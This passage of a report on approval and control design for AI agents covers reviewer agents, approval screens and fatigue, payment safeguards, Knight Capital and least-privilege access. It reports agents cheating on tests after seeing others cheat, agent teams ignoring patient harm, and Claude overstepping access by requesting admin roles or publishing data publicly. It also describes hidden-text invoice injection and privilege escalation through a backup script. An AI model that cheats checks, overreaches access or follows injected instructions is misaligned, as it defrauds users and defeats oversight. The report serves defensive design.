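Vaid then had a separate agent review the submissions. It ran on the same model as the workers but approved only one of 172 cheats, so a reviewer doesn't always share the failures of workers that use the same model. Yet 172 workers then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", and 59 of them cheated too. Keeping rejected work out of the material other agents read is a sensible precaution, although Vaid did not test it. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat. Claude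 Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Teams can also fail because each member leaves safety to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a limit on average cost, but no solution could meet both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for two older or smaller ones.

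Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether each coder had a reviewer, the coders reviewed one another or a manager reviewed everything. Reviewers explicitly told to consider the safety of the whole system were also unreliable. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles.

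The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. That agent had authority to change any file, but it was also one of the eight coders, so it was not an independent approver of its own changes. In another test, on consulting proposals, the researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command and gave it authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams that had this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did. A company could likewise name one approver who sees the complete result and can stop its release, instead of collecting separate approvals for each part.

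### Tests and proof checkers

An approver can combine a mechanical check with a model's judgement. In *Think Before You Act*, ordinary code checks dates, amounts and counts against the tool records, while a separate model judges whether the customer asked for the action. In simulated telecoms support, the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. In airline support, it rose for four models and fell for two. The telecoms gain may come largely from an extra check that stopped agents from giving up too early, so it doesn't measure how well the approver catches harmful actions.

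A *proof checker* can give a much stronger guarantee. It is a program that accepts each step of a mathematical proof only if that step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The approver then doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A persuasive explanation has no effect on the result, and if the checker is sound, repeated attempts won't get a false proof accepted.

Writing such proofs for real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A checker can go through every line, which no human reviewer could do.

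The proofs show that certain programs built from these libraries will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. They don't cover larger inputs, other ways of using the libraries, or hardware that behaves differently from the model.

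As with ActGov's checked rules, a proof covers only the property that someone stated. A proof that a refund program never crashes would not stop it from paying the wrong customer. The shop would have to state another property, such as "The refunds on an order never exceed the price the customer paid." A person still has to approve that sentence, which is much easier than checking the code or the proof. But if the sentence refers to the listed price instead of the price paid, a customer who bought a kettle at half price could get back twice what they paid, and the proof would still pass.

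## Designing the approval step

After choosing an approver, the shop has to build the step where the agent stops and waits. Suppose a customer asks for a £600 refund on a washing machine. The policy engine escalates the claim to a supervisor for a decision because it exceeds £500.

### What triggers a request

Fixed software should decide when to ask for approval, because an agent following a planted instruction may not ask. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model that reads the untrusted content behind the request, since that content could cause it to rate the request as low-risk. A model may still add a warning for fixed software to check.

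OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the software saves the state of the task and records a pending request instead of running the tool. The task resumes after the decision. Some of OpenAI's automatic checks cover only the first or last agent in a chain, so OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that carries out the action.

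Convenience settings shouldn't remove the most important triggers. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, asks before every workflow submission even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. (Its separate "autopilot" level skips confirmation altogether.)

Both risky actions and ambiguous instructions are reasons for an agent to stop. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A rule can detect changes to sensitive code, but pausing for ambiguity usually depends on the agent noticing its own uncertainty.

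### What the approver sees

The supervisor's screen for the washing machine might look like this:

| What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refund £600 to the card ending 4417 | The pending tool call |
| Order 2093: washing machine, £600 paid, delivered 12 days ago | Order database and courier's record |
| This customer's refunds over 30 days would rise from £450 to £1,050 | The policy engine's running total |
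| The shop can't recall the money once it has gone | The shop's own scoring of this tool call |
| "Drum cracked on arrival" | The agent's explanation, unverified |

The agent's explanation comes last because it may repeat the agent's mistake, or an attacker may have shaped it. Developer guidance differs on what reviewers should see. AWS recommends showing them the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences. OpenAI's advice on cybersecurity work recommends showing them the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. A supervisor needs to know what the agent was trying to do, but the screen should label that as the agent's claim and take the facts from other sources.

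Showing the literal command isn't enough, because a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't reveal what the script will do, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much the approval screen's design matters. Eighty volunteers, divided among four designs, each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

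| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

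Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The fourth screen didn't help when the violation depended on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a supervisor normally has.

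### One action with fixed details

The supervisor's approval should cover only a £600 refund on order 2093 to the card ending 4417. The software stores those details with the approval and compares them with the call immediately before executing it. If the amount or the card has changed, it must get a new approval. Without this check, an agent could obtain consent for £600 and send £6,000. Banks similarly tie a customer's authentication to one amount and one payee.

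The fixed details have to include anything that determines what the approved action will do. For example, an approval to run a script should store a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that the approval lapses if someone edits the script. The engine should also recheck its own rules before paying a refund, because the shop may have paid another refund on the same order while the supervisor was deciding.

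OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's automatic reviewer, describes a narrow form of approval. A user who disagrees with a refusal can override it for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if policy doesn't let the user override that kind of refusal.

### How long an approval lasts

Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. AWS accepts longer-lasting, standing approvals for routine operations, but points out that people then exercise judgement when they grant the approval rather than before each action. It advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of parameters or resource, and making it easy to audit and revoke. It says higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or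 need regular reconfirmation. AWS rules out "wildcard" approvals, which cover every future operation of a type.

The shop's supervisor might let the agent, until the end of January, extend the returns deadline by up to seven days on orders the courier delivered late. This permission is in effect a new deterministic rule, so the shop should test it like any other.

In practice, people often write much broader permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which is close to allowing everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of the company's own users had done the same.

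People may also avoid deciding in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and 81% of the rules they set were "ask".

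The group with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but it blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that was asked about each action separately. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan recruited part of the rules group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result suggests that people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily read them more carefully.

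### If nobody answers

A request that times out should count as refused. If unanswered requests were approved, an attacker could send a fraudulent claim overnight or flood the queue until the supervisor fell behind. OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed" when a review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

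The approval step needs to tell the agent whether its request was refused or timed out. According to OpenAI, Codex tells its agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route after a refusal. If the request times out, Codex tells the agent that the delay alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After a timeout, the shop's agent could tell the customer that the claim is waiting and submit it again in the morning. If a delay would cause harm, the shop needs someone on call to review requests.

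The log should record who received the request and when, who answered and when, and what they decided. AWS also advises checking these records for signs of fatigue. A supervisor whose typical decision time has fallen from three minutes to ten seconds may have stopped checking the requests.

### Do people still read the requests?

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex.

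The 97% figure can't establish this alone, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic concedes. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only those ten approves 99% of requests, and one who approves everything without looking approves 100%. The rejected plans are also ambiguous evidence, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a different design, whereas a single command offers little to disagree with.

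Experienced users may also have changed how they supervise. An earlier study by Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. Monitoring may work for a long coding task, but users can't interrupt a deletion that finishes in a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, so the interruptions are weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous action.

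More direct evidence favours the fatigue explanation. Anthropic's paid testers caught the planted dangerous command less often the longer a session had run. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they did this, compared with 43% of those who weren't.

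### Five hours of review a day, or twenty-five

Suppose the shop's agents take 5,000 actions a day, the engine escalates 2% of them, and each review takes three minutes:

5,000 × 0.02 × 3 minutes = 300 minutes, or five hours.

One person can do that, though with little time to spare. If the engine escalates 10% of requests, there are 500 to review, which takes 25 hours. A supervisor with only five hours gets 36 seconds per request, which leaves no time to phone the courier. The volunteers took about that long with a full log on screen, and they still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

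A 10% rate is plausible. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. At 7.2%, the shop would need 18 hours of review a day. OpenAI gave those requests to a second model, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

Averages also hide busy periods. If a faulty batch of kettles brings 40 claims in an hour, the supervisor has two hours of work to do in one, and honest claims start to time out.

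The first remedy is to write better rules so that fewer requests are escalated. If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI advises changing the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving them. Suppose 200 of the 500 requests are for refunds between £500 and £600 where the courier has recorded damage. A rule that allows these would save ten hours a day. But the shop shouldn't write the rule just because supervisors always approve such claims. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so someone should first check a sample of the claims carefully.

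The second remedy is *approval of whole plans*. The agent might list 20 refunds for the same faulty kettle, with order numbers and amounts, and a supervisor could approve the list after checking the fault once. The engine then has to allow only the refunds as listed and send any change back for approval. Grouping 20 unrelated claims would save little, because the supervisor would still have to investigate each one.

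*Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, and points out that a list of steps doesn't show which ones rest on guesses. The kettle plan should therefore separate the orders whose batch number the agent looked up from those where it assumed one.

Long tasks may also need checkpoints. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to place them by weighing the time spent on checks against the time spent redoing work when a problem is found late. Among 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

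The third remedy is *containment*, letting the agent work where its errors can be undone. For example, the agent could rewrite 300 product descriptions in a draft catalogue, and a person could review the changes once before publishing them. Coding agents can similarly work in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce the shop's 25 hours to four, but a refund desk can't expect that much because a refund takes effect only when money leaves the shop.

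### Before, during a delay, or afterwards

A person can also intervene after the agent has committed to an action. The shop might schedule the action and let someone cancel it before it takes effect, or let the action run and have someone review it afterward.

| | Approval before | Delay with a chance to cancel | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody looks | The action doesn't happen | The action goes ahead | The action has already happened |
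| Cost to harmless actions | A wait for a person | A fixed wait | None |
| Suits | Large losses that can't be recovered | Actions that can wait, where someone is likely to spot a mistake in time | Frequent actions with small or reversible effects |
| Example | A £600 refund | Erasing old product photographs | A £20 goodwill credit |

With a delay, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so a delay is a poor substitute for approval when a mistake would be serious. If staff read 60% of the notices in time and catch 80% of the mistakes in those they read, they stop only 48% of the mistakes. The delay also has to match people's working hours, since a two-hour window on Saturday night gives staff no chance to object if the office is closed until Monday.

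Delay works better when someone is likely to notice a mistake. If the agent hides the old photographs for 30 days before erasing them, a colleague who finds a blank product page can restore the picture, even without having read a notice. A supervisor doesn't have to approve each deletion, and the shop needs only a little extra storage space.

Later review can show how often the agent is wrong about actions that nobody escalated, though it can't prevent the first mistake. If 1% of the goodwill credits are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.99^300). Reviewing the sample at three minutes per credit takes 15 hours, which the shop could spread over two weeks. The sample has to be random, because an agent asked to select its own doubtful decisions will leave out the mistakes it didn't detect.

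## Payments, refunds and trading

Refunds are a small part of what the shop pays out. It also pays suppliers, in larger sums and to accounts that can change.

### Five steps in paying a supplier

| Step | What a model may do | What a rule decides | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the invoice | Read the invoice and find the order and delivery record | Whether quantities and prices agree, and whether the shop has already paid this invoice | A buyer, if the figures disagree |
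| Create or change a payee | Draft the request and point out anything odd | Whether the account is on the approved supplier list | A clerk, who phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Approve the payment | Summarise the case | Whether the invoice matches and is under £1,000 | A manager, for £1,000 or more |
| Release the money | Nothing | Whether the amount and account are the approved ones | The bank, which checks who is paying |
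| Reconcile with the bank statement | Suggest which entry belongs to which invoice | Whether every payment has one approved invoice | Someone who can't make payments, for any entry left over |

Suppose a packaging firm bills the shop £900 for 2,000 boxes, but the warehouse counted only 1,800. A model might accept the firm's explanation that the rest are on their way. The rule compares the two numbers and holds the invoice until a buyer settles the £90 difference. This works only because the count came from the warehouse. If the agent that reads the invoice can also record deliveries, it may enter the invoiced 2,000 as the number delivered, and the two numbers would match.

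Refunds are simpler because the shop can return the money to the card used for the purchase. A customer who wants the money sent to a different account is in effect asking for a new payee. The shop should send that request to a clerk even if the refund is only £40.

### Why new bank details are riskier than a payment

Wrong bank details can lose more than a single wrong payment because they redirect every payment that follows. If a kettle manufacturer bills the shop £20,000 a month and complains only after three invoices have gone unpaid, the shop has lost £60,000. Each payment would have looked routine because the goods and price were right and the supplier's name was familiar.

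The think tank RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026) describes a hypothetical very small business that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The £1,000 limit doesn't prevent this because it restricts only the size of the payment.

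The payment software should therefore take account numbers only from the supplier list, never from an invoice or email. The clerk must confirm any change to the list by calling the supplier's old phone number, since a fraudster can supply a new number along with the new account. The software can also hold the first payment to a new account for two days and notify the supplier at its old address. Many banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which catches some frauds. But the payment has to stop when the names differ, because an agent that may proceed if it finds a good explanation will sometimes accept a fraudster's explanation.

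A company may give one agent access to its mailbox, purchasing system and payment account so that the agent can handle a supplier from order to payment. A single fraudulent email could then lead the agent to place an order, record the goods as received, change the supplier's bank details and pay. When a buyer, a warehouse worker and an accounts clerk share this work, a fraudster has to deceive all three. If each of them independently believes one false email in ten, the fraud succeeds one time in 1,000, compared with one time in ten for a single agent with the same error rate.

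Dividing information and access rights among agents helps more than only giving them separate accounts. Three agents that run on the same model and all read the same email aren't much better than one, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Under a divided setup, the agent that reads email has no access to payments, and the agent that prepares payments sees only orders, delivery records and the supplier list. A shop with two staff can do this if the owner keeps control of the supplier list and leaves the routine work to the agents.

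### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers had to limit fast automated decisions long before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

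Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was built to stop sending orders once a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but not the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading.

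The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. The trades affected other investors too. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%.

This software used no AI and followed its faulty instructions exactly. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but did not adequately check the orders the router sent out. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

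Human supervision failed as well. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

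### What the market access rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market.

| Question before an order goes out | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Would it take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit? | Knight had not linked any firm-wide limit to the sending of orders |
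| Is its price or size out of bounds, alone or together with other recent orders? | A price limit existed, but it didn't cover these 212 orders |
| Does it look like a duplicate? | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Does it comply with other regulations? | Knight sent short sales (sales of borrowed shares) without the required labels and without checking that it could borrow the shares |

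With narrow exceptions, the rule also requires the broker to keep the checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so a customer whose trading program uses the broker's connection can't loosen them. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had taken these steps only superficially. Before the rule took effect, its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on leftover test data, and it fixed only that desk's system. Its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under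 the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

The placement of the check is the most useful part of the rule for the shop. Knight's error arose after the last adequate check, so a limit on what the agent is asked to do would not have caught an error like it. The shop's cumulative limits should apply at the final point before the bank, and they have to block payments automatically, without waiting for someone to notice a problem on a chart.

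Such limits cap the damage from one firm's error, but they offer less protection if many firms' models make the same mistake at once, each within its own limit. In a 2026 speech on AI trading, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, referred to measures that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

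### Consent to one amount and one payee

European payment law ties a customer's consent to a single payment, unlike a trading limit, which controls a total. Under its *strong customer authentication* rules, a bank must confirm a payer's identity with at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and create a code that works only for that amount and payee. Britain kept similar requirements after Brexit.

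But the code protects only what the payer approved. If a fraudster has already replaced the packaging firm's account number in the supplier list, the shop's owner sees a familiar name and the correct amount, and the code ties the owner's approval to the fraudster's account.

The rules treat changing a customer's list of trusted payees as more dangerous than paying someone on it. The bank may skip the extra authentication when the customer pays a listed payee, but it must require it when the customer adds a name to the list or changes one.

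This system works less well when an agent buys something while its user is asleep. Someone who asks an agent to buy boots when the price drops can't approve an exact amount and payee, because neither is known yet. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in a passage in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, argues that the requirements are designed for payments started individually by a person and don't suit agents that make many. Pinsent Masons reports that Breeden also named consent to multiple transactions among the biggest issues.

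### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to deal with this problem. It uses *mandates*, digital records of what a user has authorised, cryptographically signed so that anyone can detect a later change. The first version has three kinds. An Intent Mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, a Cart Mandate approves one exact basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the bank and card network the agent's part in the payment.

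Suppose Maria wants brown leather boots in size 6, for at most £120 including delivery, and asks her agent to buy them by Friday.

1. Her phone shows her the agent's understanding of the request. She confirms it, and the phone signs an Intent Mandate with a key it stores.
2. On Wednesday the agent finds a pair for £112 plus £5 delivery. The seller signs a basket that lists the boots, the £117 total and itself as payee.
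3. Maria isn't there, so the agent relies on the Intent Mandate. If she had been shopping alongside it, she would have seen the basket and signed a Cart Mandate for exactly those boots at £117.
4. The Payment Mandate tells her bank that an agent made the purchase without her present. The bank can pay, refuse or ask Maria to confirm.
5. The bank pays £117, and the signed records are available if anyone disputes the purchase later.

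If the seller tries to charge £171, the amount won't match the basket the seller signed. If the agent picks boots for £140, ordinary software can reject them, provided the mandate states the price limit as a number. A model still has to judge a condition such as "good quality".

An Intent Mandate is looser than a bank's authentication code. The code permits a payment of £117 to one seller, while Maria's mandate permits a payment of up to £120 to any seller with suitable boots. She could make the mandate safer by limiting it to three named shops and to boots she has a right to return, but she might then have no boots on Friday.

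The signatures can show that Maria's key authorised this kind of purchase and that nobody altered the record, but not that the purchase was wise or that she still wanted it. She may have found a pair herself on Tuesday, or the boots may fall apart in a month. The signatures also don't prove that she read the mandate carefully. People who sign several mandates a day may read them no more carefully than other approval requests.

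A valid mandate also doesn't mean that the seller is honest. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed after Next bought it. Fraudsters set up copies of the site to catch customers who were still looking for it. RUSI says that in June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shopping queries. If Maria's agent had bought from one of them for £117, every signature could have been valid. To prevent such a purchase, someone has to check the seller, for example against a list of known shops.

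### Should a bank accept an agent's instruction?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects such purchases to become common. In its July 2026 Mills Review, it foresees consumers letting agents switch providers, arrange insurance and make payments for them, according to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the review's scale of human roles includes an approver, one level below "Observer", who signs off a transfer that AI has prepared.

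The FCA applies its existing rules to AI and has not written special ones. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice to show how those rules apply. The examples cover the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and *operational resilience*, a firm's ability to keep working when something fails (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). The guidance warns about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). A bank whose payment agent and approver both depend on one provider could lose both in the same outage, so it would need a way to hold payments safely or have staff process them.

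The FCA set out its position on AI agents on 24 November. Banks and other regulated firms stay responsible for an AI system even if they bought it from someone else, and senior managers answer for the models in their area, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). Technology companies may need FCA authorisation themselves once their agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them.

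Firms must also prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists what a firm has to work out: how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. The FCA leaves firms to decide whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, but asks them to consider what liabilities that would create.

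A bank could sort payment instructions from agents as the shop sorts its own payments. It might accept small payments to people the customer has paid before, and ask the customer directly about any new payee. A ban on all such payments would be hard to enforce and could encourage people to hide their agents, because an agent that logs in with its user's password may look just like the user. Accepting every instruction would let an attacker empty an account by planting just one.

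### Who pays when an agent pays a fraudster

If the agent in RUSI's example sends £900 to a fraudster, the business has two uncertain ways to seek its money back. The first is to claim that the payment was unauthorised, because banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments. But a customer can consent to payments in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one by letting the agent settle invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay a supplier's invoice doesn't extend to following a stranger's hidden instructions. RUSI finds the rules unclear on how far advance consent goes.

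A bank can also refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent with security. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this exception was designed around human behaviour. Giving your password to a stranger is careless, but it is less clear whether giving it to a popular shopping agent is.

The second way is the UK's scheme for *authorised push payment* fraud, in which someone tricks a customer into sending money. Since October 2024 it has covered consumers, charities and very small businesses. Its definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived software. A bank could therefore argue that the first remedy doesn't apply because the payment was authorised, and that the second doesn't apply because no person was deceived.

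Where the scheme applies, the sending and receiving payment firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Freshfields (2026) warns that extending this approach to agents could expose payment firms to large total losses, because agents can authorise payments so quickly. If one hidden instruction took £900 from each of 1,000 small businesses, the sending and receiving sides would each owe £450,000. Freshfields suggests that payment firms negotiate contracts with agent developers to share such losses. In October, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon also urged bank customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer" when they let outside agents into their accounts.

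There is a case for charging banks, because they can spread the cost over many customers and freeze suspicious accounts. But banks don't see the invoice or the instructions the agent read. The developer is better placed than the bank to resist prompt injection, and the business chose what the agent could pay and to whom. The current split of losses includes neither the developer nor the business. It would be reasonable for a developer to pay when its agent breaks a limit the developer promised to enforce, and for a business to bear at least part of the loss when it set no limit.

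The FCA is working with the Treasury on payment regulation and will consider whether the rules need to change for agents, according to The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. Meanwhile, a business can protect itself by recording exactly what it allowed an agent to pay. It is much easier to argue that a payment to a new account was unauthorised if the instruction was "Existing suppliers, at the account numbers on our list, up to £1,000" than if it was "Deal with the invoices". If the payment software enforces the same limits, it will probably block the payment.

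## Access rights, code and production systems

A £1,000 payment limit gives little protection if the agent can log in as the person who sets it. The same is true of the supplier list, the approval screen and the log, so the shop must decide what its agent can access before relying on any other control. A companion report to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international review of AI safety research, sets out ten principles for managing agents. The first is *least privilege*, which means giving a person or program only the access its current job needs, and the second is a traceable identity.

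### An account of its own

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it work under its operator's login. If Priya, who runs the shop's order desk, does this, the agent can do everything she can, including editing the supplier list and deleting old orders, even though it only needs to pay refunds. A customer who tricks the agent can then use all of Priya's rights. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

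With a shared login, the log also shows Priya's name beside every action, so nobody can work out afterwards whether she or the agent deleted an order. The payment software can't stop a proposer from approving its own request, because it can't distinguish Priya from the agent. If the agent goes wrong, staff can't lock it out without locking Priya out too.

If the agent has its own account, the shop can give it one kind of access, to one set of records, for a short time. When the agent starts a batch of refunds, ordinary software checks that the batch exists and issues a credential that works only for those orders and expires after 20 minutes. A thief who copies the credential has at most 20 minutes to use it, and if the agent does one batch a day, a working credential exists for only 1.4% of the day. The narrow scope also keeps the agent from deleting a table by mistake, which the time limit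 can't do because a deletion takes only a second.

Programs not usually considered agents also need narrow credentials. In 2025, a malicious prompt appeared in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* quotes the company's explanation, "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token". The token, a credential in the extension's automated build process, gave that process more access than it needed.

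### A request for read-only access

Anthropic describes a near miss in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

Nobody had attacked the agent. The mistake would also have been easy to miss. Someone with full control can read the bills, so a test of whether the new access worked would have passed.

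The classifier stopped two other actions inside Anthropic. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. After each block, Claude found a safer method or asked the user.

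Anthropic chose these cases to show the classifier working, and the same classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's coding study. Ordinary permissions could have stopped all three actions without a model's judgement. A company can let an agent hand out roles only from a short list that includes "read billing" but not "administrator". It can block uploads to outside sites at the network level and let the agent's account stop only the jobs it started. An engineer who needs to stop 2,000 pods can use a separate account.

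### The agent's own permissions, logs and rules

An agent may ask for more access, but it must never approve the request. If it could, it could give itself the access it needs to get around every other limit. It also must not approve its own changes to the policy engine's rules, the approver's instructions or the log. An agent that can edit the log can remove the evidence of its other actions, so the log should be kept on a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them.

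Locking the permissions screen isn't enough, because one account can often act through another. Suppose the shop's agent can't delete anything, but it can edit the script that makes the nightly backups, and that script runs with an administrator's rights. The agent can add a line to the script and the deletion happens at midnight. An account's effective rights are its own rights plus those of everything it can control:

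**E(a) = R(a) ∪ E(b₁) ∪ E(b₂) ∪ …**

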